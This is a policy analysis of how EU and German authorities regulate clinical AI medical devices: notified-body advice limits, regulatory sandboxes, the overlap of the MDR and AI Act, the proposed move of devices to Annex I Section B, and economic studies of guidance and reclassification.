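The Johner Institute makes money from companies that have to meet regulatory requirements. Its *Medical devices with artificial intelligence* describes the uncertainty around these products and offers manufacturers help through audits and licensing. A longer and more complicated checklist would bring the firm more work, as would being known for writing it. The guideline's licence reduces this advantage because it lets other consultancies use the guideline in paid work, as long as they don't sell the document itself.

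The checklist shows little sign of padding. Much of it is ordinary good practice in machine learning, and a clear list can save a company from hiring a consultant. The choice of authors is more concerning, because none of them represented a hospital, a health insurer or a patient group. A company can therefore satisfy the whole list without finding out whether anybody will pay for its product, which Higgins and Madai treat as one of the first things to settle.

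Public authorities share responsibility for this arrangement. In August 2022 the MDCG asked notified bodies to develop common guidance for manufacturers, and Team-NB and IG-NB present their questionnaire as a response. The authorities could have held a public consultation on the result and still kept the speed of this approach. The notified bodies could also credit the guideline in their references, so that readers would know a consultancy had helped to shape the questions.

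### What a notified body may tell a company

The MDR forbids notified bodies to advise manufacturers on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of the devices they assess, even though they know better than any consultant what they will accept. If a notified body's staff helped to design a manufacturer's study, they would later have to judge their own work. They would also be judging it for a customer that pays the body's fees and could choose a different one next time.

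Despite the ban, the MDR allows notified bodies to exchange technical information and regulatory guidance with a manufacturer applying for an assessment. They may also provide general training that isn't tailored to one client. In its 2022 paper, the MDCG encouraged them to hold "structured dialogues" with a manufacturer before and during the assessment. The notified body can explain its procedure, the documents it needs and how it interprets a requirement, but it can't work out the company's solution.

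This line can be hard to draw. The mammogram company in the earlier example planned to test its software on 20 cancers in women with very dense breasts, and the result was too uncertain to pass. In a structured dialogue, the notified body could have explained that it expects a statistical justification for each important group of patients. If the company had asked how many cancers would be enough, answering would have come close to advising on the study's design. A cautious notified body might refuse to answer, and the company would learn that 20 was too few only after running the test.

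The FDA can give more direct advice. In a free pre-submission, a company describes its product and planned study in writing and asks specific questions. The agency aims to reply in writing within about 70 days and can also hold a meeting. The mammogram company could ask whether 80 cancers would be enough. The FDA's feedback doesn't guarantee clearance, but it comes from the agency that will make the decision. The FDA also has less reason to please the company, because the company can't take its application to a competing American regulator.

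The BioMed Alliance wants manufacturers to be able to consult notified bodies more easily about the clinical evidence they will need. This seems reasonable, because telling a company how much evidence it needs is different from helping to produce it. However, notified bodies might compete for customers by asking for less evidence. They could reduce this risk by publishing anonymised versions of their answers, which would let the authorities compare them and give other developers the same information.

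### Regulatory sandboxes in Germany

A regulatory sandbox gives a company closer and longer contact with regulators while it develops or tests a product. The AI Act, as first adopted, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2026. Germany prepared by simulating one with two start-ups, avisé labs and Katulu, both working on medical devices.

ZEVEDI's *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“* (2026), the final report by a Hessian research centre, describes a seven-month pilot project that began in May 2025. The sandbox phase took about five of those months. Three public bodies ran the pilot: the Bundesnetzagentur (which regulates telecommunications and energy networks), the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse.

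The pilot did not test any software because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could be sure of using lawfully. The discussions instead focused on how the AI Act, the MDR and data protection law fit together. Each company received a closing report with recommendations. The authorities could point out legal requirements but not give legal advice in the strict sense, and ZEVEDI warns that companies often expect more.

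ZEVEDI recommends admitting only companies with a legal problem that also affects others and that a lawyer couldn't easily solve. Their software should be advanced enough to test but not yet finished. These conditions make sense for a service that is free to small companies, since the authorities would otherwise give a few of them an unfair advantage over their competitors. But they also exclude many teams that need help, because a general need for advice doesn't qualify them.

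Other companies benefit mainly from what the authorities publish. In May 2026 the authorities released a roadmap of what the AI Act requires for high-risk medical devices in addition to the MDR's requirements. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of guidance for artificial intelligence in medical devices* (2026) calls the roadmap a compact overview and explains that companies still have to assess their own products. The EU amended the AI Act two months later, so the roadmap needed checking against the new text.

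A company that successfully completes a regulatory sandbox still has to go to a notified body. The AI Act requires notified bodies to take the sandbox's closing report positively into account, but they make their own decision. If the people who will assess the product don't take part in the sandbox, the company could spend months getting answers that its notified body later questions.

Germany is nevertheless expanding its work on regulatory sandboxes. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) reports that the agency is setting up an AI sandbox under a draft federal law. In May 2026 the health ministry began exploring the market for separate healthcare sandboxes (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, 2026). These could bring in more medical expertise, but they would also give developers another office to choose from.

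### Britain's AI Airlock

Britain's equivalent, the AI Airlock, started earlier and worked with more products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates both medicines and devices, launched it in 2024 and selected five technologies for the pilot. They included Philips software that drafts part of a radiology report, a Lenus Health tool that predicts outcomes for patients with a chronic lung disease, and an AutoMedica chatbot that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. The MHRA chose seven more for a second phase in 2025.

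Its published findings from the British pilot concern problems that many products share, such as how to explain an output to a clinician, how to detect answers that a language model has made up, and how to monitor a product after launch. A company can answer these questions only by testing software, whereas the German pilot mostly dealt with how several laws fit together.

Another advantage of the Airlock is that the device regulator, the MHRA, runs it and works with approved bodies, Britain's counterpart to notified bodies, though taking part does not amount to approval. Without a comparison group, the results can't show whether participants reached the market sooner than they otherwise would have, and the MHRA probably picked promising companies. The Airlock's two phases selected 12 technologies, whereas the FDA's list of AI devices grew by 163 in the year to September 2026. A sandbox this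 small can have a large effect only if other developers use its findings.

### Support for university teams

Many products start in university teams, but these teams get less from these services. They often can't afford a consultant, and their prototype may be too immature for a sandbox. They also have to decide who will be the legal manufacturer. A university that wants to put its own software on the market needs a quality management system and is responsible for the product after sale. Otherwise it has to hand the project to a company, which will want evidence that the early work meets its needs.

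In Germany, fit4translation helps academic teams turn medical software into products and represents them in the debate over device law. After the European Commission proposed changes to the MDR, fit4translation and TMF, a German association for medical research networks, began preparing a commentary from the viewpoint of academic research. TMF announced this alongside the Commission's *New Measures for the EU Health Sector* (2025) and invited professional societies to contribute. The commentary was due in March 2026 and focused on medical software and digital devices.

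Early support of this kind is promising because the team can still easily change its plans for data and trials. Its effect would also be fairly easy to measure. A programme with more suitable applicants than it can help could choose among them at random and later compare how many of the selected and unselected teams found a manufacturer or obtained a certificate.

### Deadlines and a larger role for the Agency

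The Commission has already acted on delays through Implementing Regulation 2026/977, which covers notified bodies' procedures and timelines. The Commission had found that unpredictable timelines were one of the existing system's main faults, and they are especially hard on small companies. A start-up that spends €150,000 a month needs an extra €900,000 if certification takes six months longer than planned. Even if the average wait stayed the same, a reliable date would help the company raise the right amount of money.

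However, a notified body that still has too few assessors could meet its deadlines by accepting fewer applications, and an unknown company with unusual software would be easy to turn away.

The December 2025 proposal would give the European Medicines Agency a larger advisory role. The expert panels would cover more fields and have more influence on regulatory decisions. The Agency would also help national authorities coordinate on matters such as clinical evidence, safety incidents, and whether a product is a medical device and, if so, which class it belongs to. Coordination on classification could be particularly useful for AI developers, who often need to settle their product's classification before they can plan anything else.

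Under the proposal, notified bodies, not the Agency, would still certify devices. Member states would remain responsible for the notified bodies, and the MDCG would remain the main governing body. The notified bodies' coordination group would report directly to the MDCG, which might help reduce differences between notified bodies.

In March 2025, the BioMed Alliance had asked for more: a devices division within an expanded Agency, and EU networks of regulators with clinical experience who could advise developers and people running trials. Its member societies would presumably supply many of the experts, so they have an interest in the plan, but they also know which clinical outcomes matter.

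Such a division would be the closest thing Europe has had to a single office for device developers. Its value would depend on whether notified bodies had to accept its advice. If the division told the mammogram company that 80 cancers were enough but the notified body could still insist on 200, the company would be no more certain how many it needed.

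## Combining the European Union's device law and AI law

From August 2028, a notified body that assesses a clinical AI product will have to check it against both the MDR and the AI Act. Software that reads mammograms, for example, falls under both laws because it is a medical device and an AI system. A bill now before the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, could leave the MDR as almost the only law for such products.

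### When a medical device counts as high-risk AI

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under a law listed in the Act's Annex I and needs assessment by an independent body. The list includes the MDR and the IVDR, so any AI software that is itself a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body is high-risk.

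The high-risk label is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular product is. It applies to the mammogram reader, but also to a class IIa program that only measures the size of an organ, and it doesn't raise the MDR class of either. A class I program, which needs no notified body, isn't high-risk by this route, and neither is a tool that a hospital builds for its own patients under the MDR's exemption for in-house devices.

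AI inside a larger machine is harder to classify. A CT scanner might use one model to set the radiation dose and another to suggest the order of the day's scans. In July 2026 the European Union narrowed its definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. The dose model would still count as a safety component, but the scheduling model probably wouldn't. The change doesn't affect the mammogram reader, because that software is the whole device.

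### Duties for the makers of a mammogram reader

| Duty | Under the MDR | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health and safety | Adds risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Quality management | Run a documented system | Adds procedures for managing data, among others |
| Technical file | Describe the device, its tests and its clinical evidence | Adds the model's design and training data |
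| Accuracy and security | Show that the software works reliably and resists unauthorised access | Adds protection against attacks on the model or its training data |
| Monitoring after sale | Collect experience from use and act on it | Adds continued compliance with the AI Act |
| Serious incidents | Report serious harm to patients | Report breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| Training data | No specific duty | Use representative data and check them for bias |
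| Logs | No specific duty | Make the software record events automatically |
| Human oversight | General duties on safe use and instructions | Design the software so that radiologists can understand its limits and overrule it |
| Use in the hospital | Few duties | The hospital assigns competent staff to oversee the software and keeps its logs for at least six months |

The two laws overlap in areas from risk management to monitoring after sale, and the extra work in these areas should be modest. A company can add AI risks to its existing risk management, keep a single technical file, and extend its monitoring plan. Incident reporting barely overlaps, because companies report harm to patients only through the MDR's system.

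The European Union overstated the case when it declared in the July 2026 amendment that the AI Act complements product laws such as the MDR "without duplicating them", since the same amendment gives the Commission the power to remove duplicate duties.

The AI Act's main additions to the MDR are its duties on training data, logs and human oversight. A Commission official's statement that the MDR doesn't cover human oversight, data integrity or bias is slightly too strong if taken literally. A company can hardly show that its product works in the intended patients if its test data leave some of them out, and notified bodies already ask about training data in their voluntary questionnaire. But the MDR's wording is general, so a notified body that wanted to insist on a particular check for bias would have a stronger case under the AI Act.

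Human oversight matters more when software determines how many radiologists read a scan, as in the Swedish MASAI trial. If a single radiologist trusts a low risk score too readily, no second reader can catch the mistake. The AI Act requires the company to consider this tendency to overtrust software when designing its product, while the MDR treats it as one of many possible errors in use.

The AI Act also gives hospitals largely new duties. The MDR mainly regulates companies that make, import or distribute devices, and it places few obligations on a hospital that buys certified software. Under the AI Act, the hospital must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system's performance. Meeting these duties doesn't guarantee that the hospital will use the software well, but the Act does make somebody responsible for monitoring it.

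### What the official guidance settles

In June 2025 the MDCG and the AI Act's board of national representatives published MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance on how the two laws apply together. It confirms that a company can use one quality system and one set of technical documents for both laws.

The guidance is less helpful on difficult cases. German manufacturers complained that it mostly repeats the two laws without interpreting them, and that it doesn't settle how to treat product changes and clinical studies. They also wanted a clearer explanation of "safety component", which the July 2026 amendment has since provided. Because the guidance predates that amendment, companies can't rely on it for dates.

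### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two lists, and a manufacturer's duties depend heavily on which list contains its sector's law. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products. Manufacturers follow the sector's usual procedure, but the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The mammogram company would apply to one notified body, which would check the product against both laws.

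Section B includes the laws on cars, trains and aircraft. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules for each sector. Until it does so, a car maker has no duty under the AI Act to check its training data for bias. Under the July amendment, the sector laws are expected to incorporate the requirements "in due course", but there is no general deadline.

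This indirect method can leave gaps, as it did in aviation. The AI Act of 2024 required the Commission to consider the AI requirements when it made certain aviation rules. Two years later the European Union had to add the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation law so that the requirements would be "fully covered".

The July amendment handled machinery more carefully. It moved the machinery law from Section A to Section B, but also required the Commission to add AI requirements to that law and make them apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. Machine makers will therefore have one main law to follow, with much the same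 protection as under the AI Act.

One side effect of moving medical devices to Section B is that hospitals would lose their new duties, because the AI Act's rules for users of high-risk systems would no longer apply to devices. The Commission might not be able to restore those duties through technical rules under the MDR, which mostly binds manufacturers.

Access to testing would also change. The amended AI Act lets companies test high-risk medical AI in real conditions before it goes on sale, provided they also follow the MDR's rules on clinical studies. For products in Section B, companies can do this only in member states that choose to set up a framework for it. The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes would also be closed to medical devices until the MDR contained the AI requirements.

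### From the December 2025 proposal to Regulation 2026/1744

Two bills have addressed how the AI Act treats medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, including later deadlines. On 16 December it proposed a wider reform of the MDR and IVDR that would also move both laws from Section A to Section B.

On 7 May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached agreement on the AI bill. They moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A. The European Union adopted the result on 8 July as Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July. But the December proposal is still going through Parliament and the Council, and if they adopt it as the Commission wrote it, medical devices will move to Section B.

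The AI Act's high-risk duties are currently due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Products already on the market have an exemption, but systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. Manufacturers could easily miss this limit, which could cover software sold to public hospitals, depending on whether a hospital counts as a public authority.

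The Commission must create a simplified technical documentation form for small companies, and notified bodies must accept it. The form covers only what the AI Act requires, so a small company still needs the full documentation for the MDR.

### The power to limit duplicate duties

Regulation 2026/1744 also lets the Commission reduce double regulation while keeping devices in Section A. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, but only where the sector's own law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

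Article 2(13) and recital 5 both specify delegated acts, although commentators disagree about whether the Commission would use these or implementing acts. The difference matters because Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting to it, whereas a committee of national representatives oversees implementing acts. The recital says the Commission may adopt delegated acts, but the article requires it to do so by 2 August 2027.

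Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If the Commission adopts an act on the last possible day, the act could enter into force as late as February 2028. The mammogram company would then learn only six months before its duties began which of them it could drop.

The Commission's power to remove duplicated duties would probably reduce paperwork more than it would change the substantive requirements. The duties of importers, distributors and authorised representatives are the easiest to remove, because the MDR already has close equivalents. Much of the quality management article could also be removed. Risk management is harder, because the MDR covers health and safety but not every risk to fundamental rights. The Commission could hardly remove the duties on training data, logs or human oversight, since the MDR has nothing equivalent.

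The power doesn't extend to Article 26, which contains the hospital's duties, or to the two articles on monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The AI Act already limits the duplication in those two articles for medical devices.

### Who will check the AI

The added duties also create more work for notified bodies, which need staff who understand both machine learning and medicine. The amendment lets notified bodies designated under the MDR start assessing AI without waiting for a separate designation, as long as their MDR designation included checks on matters such as independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin.

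Each new designation will use codes to specify which product law a body may work under and which kinds of AI it may assess. To certify the mammogram reader, a body would need the codes for medical devices and for systems that process images and video. Generative AI has its own code, so a body that can assess the mammogram reader might not be able to assess a chatbot that answers doctors' questions. The codes could help companies find a suitable assessor, which is often difficult now. They could also show that there are very few assessors for newer types of product.

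The amendment is meant to let assessment bodies submit a single application for designation under both laws, but authorities are required to offer it only where the sector's law provides for one. The MDR, which the EU adopted seven years before the AI Act, contains no such procedure. Parliament and the Council could add it through the device reform. But if they move devices to Section B in the same reform, notified bodies for devices will no longer need a designation under the AI Act.

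### The December 2025 proposal and AI

The European Commission's proposed change to the AI Act would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B. Its one-sentence summary of the change gives no deadline for writing the AI Act's requirements into device law, whereas the later arrangement for machinery includes one.

Other parts of the proposal would affect AI products even if devices stayed in Section A. The Commission wants to change the MDR's classification rules to put some software in lower risk classes. If the program that measures an organ dropped from class IIa to class I, it would no longer need assessment by a notified body, so it would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act.

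Class IIa and IIb devices that still need a notified body would face a lighter check. The notified body would examine the technical documents of only one representative device from a group, or even from a company's whole portfolio. This is reasonable for ten sizes of the same surgical clamp but riskier for ten AI models, because a model that finds lung nodules well is weak evidence that the same company's model for brain bleeds works.

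The proposal would also add some useful rules for software to the MDR. A manufacturer and its notified body could agree in advance on a plan for future changes, an arrangement much like the American one. The MDR's safety requirements would explicitly mention cybersecurity, and member states or the Commission could set up sandboxes for emerging technologies under device law. These sandboxes would partly replace the ones that device makers would lose under the AI Act.

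The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, which it judged neither necessary nor appropriate "in terms of timing and efficiency". It instead published a staff document with its evidence and an estimate of the savings. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts the savings at €3.3 billion a year, of which €2.4 billion is administrative. That figure covers the whole reform and does not measure how much manufacturers would save from leaving Section A or what patients might lose.

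The Commission's consultation is also a weak basis for the move. Of 427 valid submissions, 260 came from companies and business associations, five from notified bodies and one from a consumer organisation. The Commission reports that respondents supported more consistency between device law and AI law, but removing duplicate duties within Section A would also achieve that, so their support is not evidence for Section B in particular.

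### The committee vote of 3 December 2026

Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the device reform on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Together, these reports suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B or something close to it. The exact wording matters because a deadline for adding AI rules to the MDR would change the effect of the move.

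The full Parliament still has to endorse the committee's position, and the Council has to adopt its own. Representatives of both then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help, and Parliament and the Council must each approve that text before it becomes law. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported in July that the negotiations could start at the end of the year. With the committee voting only in December, early 2027 now seems more likely.

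The AI Act's duties for devices begin in August 2028, about 20 months after the committee's vote. That should be enough time to finish negotiations, although the vote came nearly a year after the Commission's proposal. If negotiations continue past the summer of 2028, manufacturers could have to meet the AI Act's requirements for a few months before the EU removes them.

### The case for moving devices

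MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, supports the move to Section B. It argues that the MDR already controls the risks of medical software, so a second layer of rules would add cost and delay without making products much safer. The DIHK (2026), which represents German chambers of commerce, similarly complains that the AI Act makes the regulation of device software more complex and overlapping.

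German manufacturers have also asked for a less drastic solution. BVMed's *AI-Act für Medizinprodukte mit MDR verzahnen, MDR als lex specialis bestätigen* (2025) calls for the AI Act's requirements to fit fully into existing MDR processes, and for the MDR to take precedence as the more specific law. The association asked for an extra 24 months to prepare, and Regulation 2026/1744 gave device makers 12. The regulation's rules on shared quality systems and documents partly meet the request for integration, but they don't give the MDR general precedence.

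The manufacturers' best argument is that the same device authorities could interpret all the rules together if they were in the MDR. Each law has its own terms, guidance and authorities, and a company can lose months when these conflict, for instance over whether an update needs a new assessment. But many of the duties manufacturers would escape are not duplicates. Checking training data for bias, for example, costs money because it is extra work, and that work may protect patients.

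The Commission argues that its reform is compatible with EU AI policy because the two pursue the same objectives. But shared objectives don't guarantee equivalent rules, and this defence is hard to reconcile with the official's list of matters that the MDR doesn't cover. The Commission could resolve this by committing to add those matters to the MDR.

### The case for keeping devices in Section A

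The TÜV-Verband has campaigned against the move for months. In September 2026, as EU health ministers met to discuss the reform, it warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that devices could leave the AI Act almost unnoticed as part of the larger reform. It also questioned the logic of demanding tests for AI while deleting the rules on AI. TIC Council, the international association of testing and certification companies, also wants devices to stay in Section A.

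Both associations have a commercial interest because their members sell testing. Fewer requirements would leave those members with less to check, and the proposed cuts to notified bodies' work under the MDR would reduce their income further. Manufacturers have the opposite interest because they pay for the tests, so neither side's warnings are good evidence about the effects on patients.

Some of the TÜV-Verband's claims can be checked regardless of its motives. It is right that the change could pass with little scrutiny, because the Commission's summary covers it in one sentence and no impact assessment examined it. It is also right that the two parts of the reform reinforce each other, since a product could lose the AI Act's requirements and move to a lower risk class in the same year. How many patients this would harm is much less certain, because nobody has yet seen how the AI Act's high-risk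 duties work for medical devices.

### Consolidation or postponement

Regulatory consolidation is supposed to leave one coherent set of rules. Moving the MDR from one list in the AI Act to another removes the Act's duties from device makers, but the missing requirements still have to be written into the MDR.

For example, the duties of a company that plans to launch its mammogram reader in January 2029 depend on what Parliament and the Council decide.

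| Decision | Rules for a product launched in January 2029 |
|---|---|
| Devices stay in Section A | The MDR and the AI Act, without any duties that the Commission has limited |
| Devices move to Section B, with a deadline like machinery's | The MDR, with AI requirements written into it |
| Devices move to Section B, with no deadline | The MDR alone, until the Commission adds AI requirements |

Moving devices with a deadline would be real consolidation, because the company would have one main law covering both medical and AI risks and would know when the requirements applied. The EU would still have to decide what happens to the hospital's duties. It would also have to write the new requirements in time, and the late standards for the AI Act are a reason to doubt that it would.

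Moving devices without a deadline would mostly postpone the rules. The company would have less to do at launch, but it couldn't know whether the Commission would add requirements in 2030, in 2035 or never. If they came in 2030, it might have to change a product already in use, for example by adding logs, or test it on groups of patients missing from its original data. Without any new requirements, the move would in effect deregulate AI-specific risks.

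There are good reasons to postpone a duty until a known date, but they don't justify leaving the date open. Most of the AI Act's standards don't exist yet, and requirements written in 2030 could draw on experience from other sectors. A delay might also let notified bodies hire the experts they need.

Keeping devices in Section A would consolidate the law less than moving them to Section B, because two laws would remain. The practical result could still be fairly similar if the Commission uses its new power well and notified bodies carry out one combined assessment. The company already knows the main requirements and when they apply. It doesn't yet know which duties the Commission will limit, or whether Parliament and the Council will move devices to Section B afterwards.

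Until they decide, the company should start with work it would need under any of the three outcomes. Representative test data will help it meet the MDR's requirement for clinical evidence, and radiologists are more likely to trust software whose limits they understand. Event logs cost much less to include in the first version than to add later. Separate documents for the AI Act can wait at least until the Commission publishes its limits on duplicate duties, which it must do by August 2027.

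Parliament and the Council could remove much of the remaining uncertainty by copying the machinery clause into the device reform. This would give manufacturers the single law they want and set the Commission a deadline for carrying over the protections that the TÜV-Verband fears losing. If the two institutions can't agree on a deadline, leaving devices in Section A would at least spare developers another change of plan.

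## What has been measured about guidance, common rules and regulatory cost

The studies that come closest to testing Madai and Higgins's remedy concern medical devices in general, and most are American. Economists have measured what happened when the FDA published guidance for a type of device or moved a type into a lower risk class. In Europe, the MDR changed the rules for every manufacturer at once, which makes its effects much harder to measure.

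### Published guidance and approval times

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the FDA's approval process than the ones that followed. Drugs showed no such delay, and if anything the first drug in a market was approved about a week faster than the second.

Stern's doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), contains an earlier version of the study and explains the method in detail. It uses FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007. Stern compared devices that shared an FDA product code, a narrow category such as one kind of stent, and controlled for differences between companies, medical specialities and years. Stern estimated that the delay cost at least $6.7 million, compared with an average development cost of $94 million.

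Stern tested whether the first device of its kind is delayed because reviewers need time to understand a new technology. Across 183 implantable defibrillators, pacemakers and other heart devices, being first in an FDA product code added 5.3 to 7.2 months, while being first with the technology itself had no detectable effect. For example, the FDA approved its first implantable defibrillator in 1984 and later created new product codes for versions with a different design. The first device in a new code still faced a delay, although reviewers already knew how defibrillators worked. Stern concluded that much of the delay comes from uncertainty about what an application should contain and how the FDA will judge it.

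Guidance can reduce that kind of uncertainty, so Stern compared approval times before and after each of four FDA guidance documents from 2008 and 2010, which covered nine product codes.

| Device type | Applications | Average approval before guidance | Average approval after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 9 | 15.4 months | 8.8 months |
| Other stents in blood vessels | 42 | 13.5 months | 8.0 months |
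| Heart valves | 6 | 11.8 months | 9.0 months |
| Catheters that destroy faulty heart tissue | 7 | 14.3 months | 9.4 months |

The FDA may have written guidance for the most popular devices, which could have become quicker to approve anyway. To allow for this, Stern matched each device that had guidance with two similar ones that had none. The most cautious estimate was that guidance shortened approval by 6.1 months, or 41%.

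This is the best evidence that published guidance helps device companies, but it is limited. Only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance. Stern's other estimates are as high as ten months, more than the raw drop for any of the four device types, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Also, if the FDA writes guidance once its reviewers have worked out how to assess a device, approvals would have sped up even without the document.

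The study also covers only devices that the FDA approved, so it can't show whether guidance raised the share of applications that succeeded or stopped companies from giving up before they applied. Saving six months at the end of an eight-year development process brings a product to patients about 6% sooner. That is a useful gain, but Madai and Higgins predict something much larger, a higher success rate.

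Stern also cites a 2009 study by Chatterji, which found that familiarity with regulatory procedures predicted the success of venture-backed device companies better than technical knowledge did. This supports the view that ignorance of regulation holds companies back. However, founders may learn the procedures by working in the industry, and a written guideline might be a poor substitute for that experience. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* is a literature review that borrows Stern's distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. It also describes lack of knowledge as an obstacle for start-ups, but doesn't measure how many products this has stopped.

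Small companies seem to avoid going first. Under one of Stern's definitions, companies short of money made up 10% of those that were first in a product code and 19% of those that followed. The difference is only weakly significant, and under another definition it could easily be due to chance. If it is real, publishing guidance earlier might encourage more small companies to go first.

### Devices moved to a lower risk class

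The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, class II devices usually take the 510(k) route, and most class I manufacturers only have to register their facility. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, whose self-reported FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for a 510(k).

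The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower regulatory class. Rogers studied 12 types that the FDA moved from class III to class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, and 56 that it moved from class II to class I, such as ventilator tubing. For each type, Rogers compared changes in patents, new companies and injuries with those over the same years in similar types that stayed in their class. The two groups had followed similar trends before the moves, which makes it more likely that the moves caused the later differences.

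| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 140–337%, as were new devices submitted | Up 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | Up 600%, counted by FDA submissions | Up 72%, counted by patents |
| Prices of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Hospitalisations reported to the FDA | No clear change, possibly a rise | Down 61–71% |

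The largest percentage increases start from very small numbers. Before the move to class II, an average device type attracted 0.1 new companies a year, or one per decade. A 600% increase raises that to 0.7 a year, or about one every 17 months. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* gives absolute figures from an earlier version of the study. The annual number of new devices rose by 2.3 from a base of 0.5, and the annual number of patents rose by 15 from a base of 8.

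Some of the new submissions were probably for existing products. Submissions jumped as soon as the class changed, and Rogers suggests that companies already had products, some of them on sale in Europe, that hadn't been worth taking through premarket approval. Patents rose more slowly, as would be expected if companies were also starting new research.

Submissions rose by about 850% among companies with the least experience of FDA reviews and by about 50% among those with the most. This fits Madai and Higgins's claim that many newcomers struggle with regulation. But submissions rose because the FDA replaced its requirements with easier ones, not because newcomers became better at meeting the old ones. Higgins and Madai reject easing requirements for clinical AI.

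The move to class II partly resembles standardisation, because the FDA relies less on clinical evidence for each product and more on controls for the whole device type. Rogers can't separate the benefit of common controls from that of having less to prove. Merging two laws without lowering their requirements would save a company only the duplicated work, so the effect on innovation would probably be much smaller than the percentages in the table.

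Surprisingly, injuries fell after the FDA removed most of its checks on class II devices. Rogers argues that companies could use FDA clearance as a defence in court, and had more to fear from lawsuits once they lost it. Two findings support this. Safety improved more among large companies, which have more to lose in court, and it didn't change after a 2015 round of reclassification in which companies had no such defence to lose. An effect that depends on American lawsuits may not appear in Europe.

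For devices that moved from class III to class II, the preferred comparison points to a rise in hospitalisations that could be due to chance. With only 12 device types, the study could easily miss real harm. Younger device types also did worse. Rogers estimates that the share of serious events among all reported problems falls only if a type has existed for about 30 years when it leaves class III, or about 63 years when it leaves class II. These thresholds are rough, but clinical AI products are much younger than 63 years. The study therefore only weakly supports the European Commission's proposal to lower the risk class of some software, although it is good evidence that regulatory costs deter companies.

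Testing requirements also produce information about product quality. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares the United States with the EU before the MDR, when US regulators required proof that many devices worked and EU regulators mainly required proof of safety. In their economic model, more testing delays products and raises costs but helps doctors choose better ones. Grennan and Town found that the EU would have gained from more testing, but they could not distinguish the US level from the best trade-off. This is compatible with Rogers's findings, which concern established devices that doctors had less left to learn about. Clinical AI products are mostly new, so the case for testing them is stronger than for established devices such as contact lenses.

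### Evidence from AI devices

Research on AI devices is mostly descriptive. *The Regulation of Medical AI* (Stern, 2022) presents data on which companies and countries the devices come from and on their adverse events and recalls, then discusses what regulation might mean for innovation. The 2026 counts by Ren and colleagues and by Abulibdeh and colleagues show that many authorised products have little supporting clinical evidence. Neither count measures whether guidance or cheaper regulation changed the number of useful products.

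Stern's result for guidance may not carry over to most AI devices, because it comes from premarket approval and almost all AI devices took the 510(k) route. A 510(k) applicant compares its device with an earlier one, and can already get some idea of what the FDA will accept from that device's public summary. Guidance might therefore save these companies less time. It could save more time for De Novo products, which have no earlier device to follow.

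Researchers could test this with data the FDA already publishes, which include each device's type and its submission and approval dates. They could compare AI device types that received specific guidance with similar types that didn't. General guidance is less useful for this test. The FDA's guidance on planned model changes, for example, became available to every AI developer at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group.

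### What surveys show about the MDR

The EU made a far bigger change than any covered in the American studies. Since May 2021, the MDR has applied directly in every member state, replacing directives that each state had to write into its own law. It also requires more clinical evidence, sets stricter conditions for notified bodies and puts many existing products into higher risk classes.

The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) accompanied its proposal to change the law. According to the Commission's summary, patients are beginning to benefit from safer devices and greater transparency, but compliance costs are high and often out of proportion to the risk. Some devices have become less available, particularly innovative ones and those for small groups of patients. The Commission had proposed the law itself, so its criticisms are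 more convincing than its praise. It also concedes that uneven clinical evidence makes it harder to show that the law has met its safety aims.

The most important finding for regulatory consolidation is that national authorities and notified bodies still apply the law differently, even though the same text is binding everywhere.

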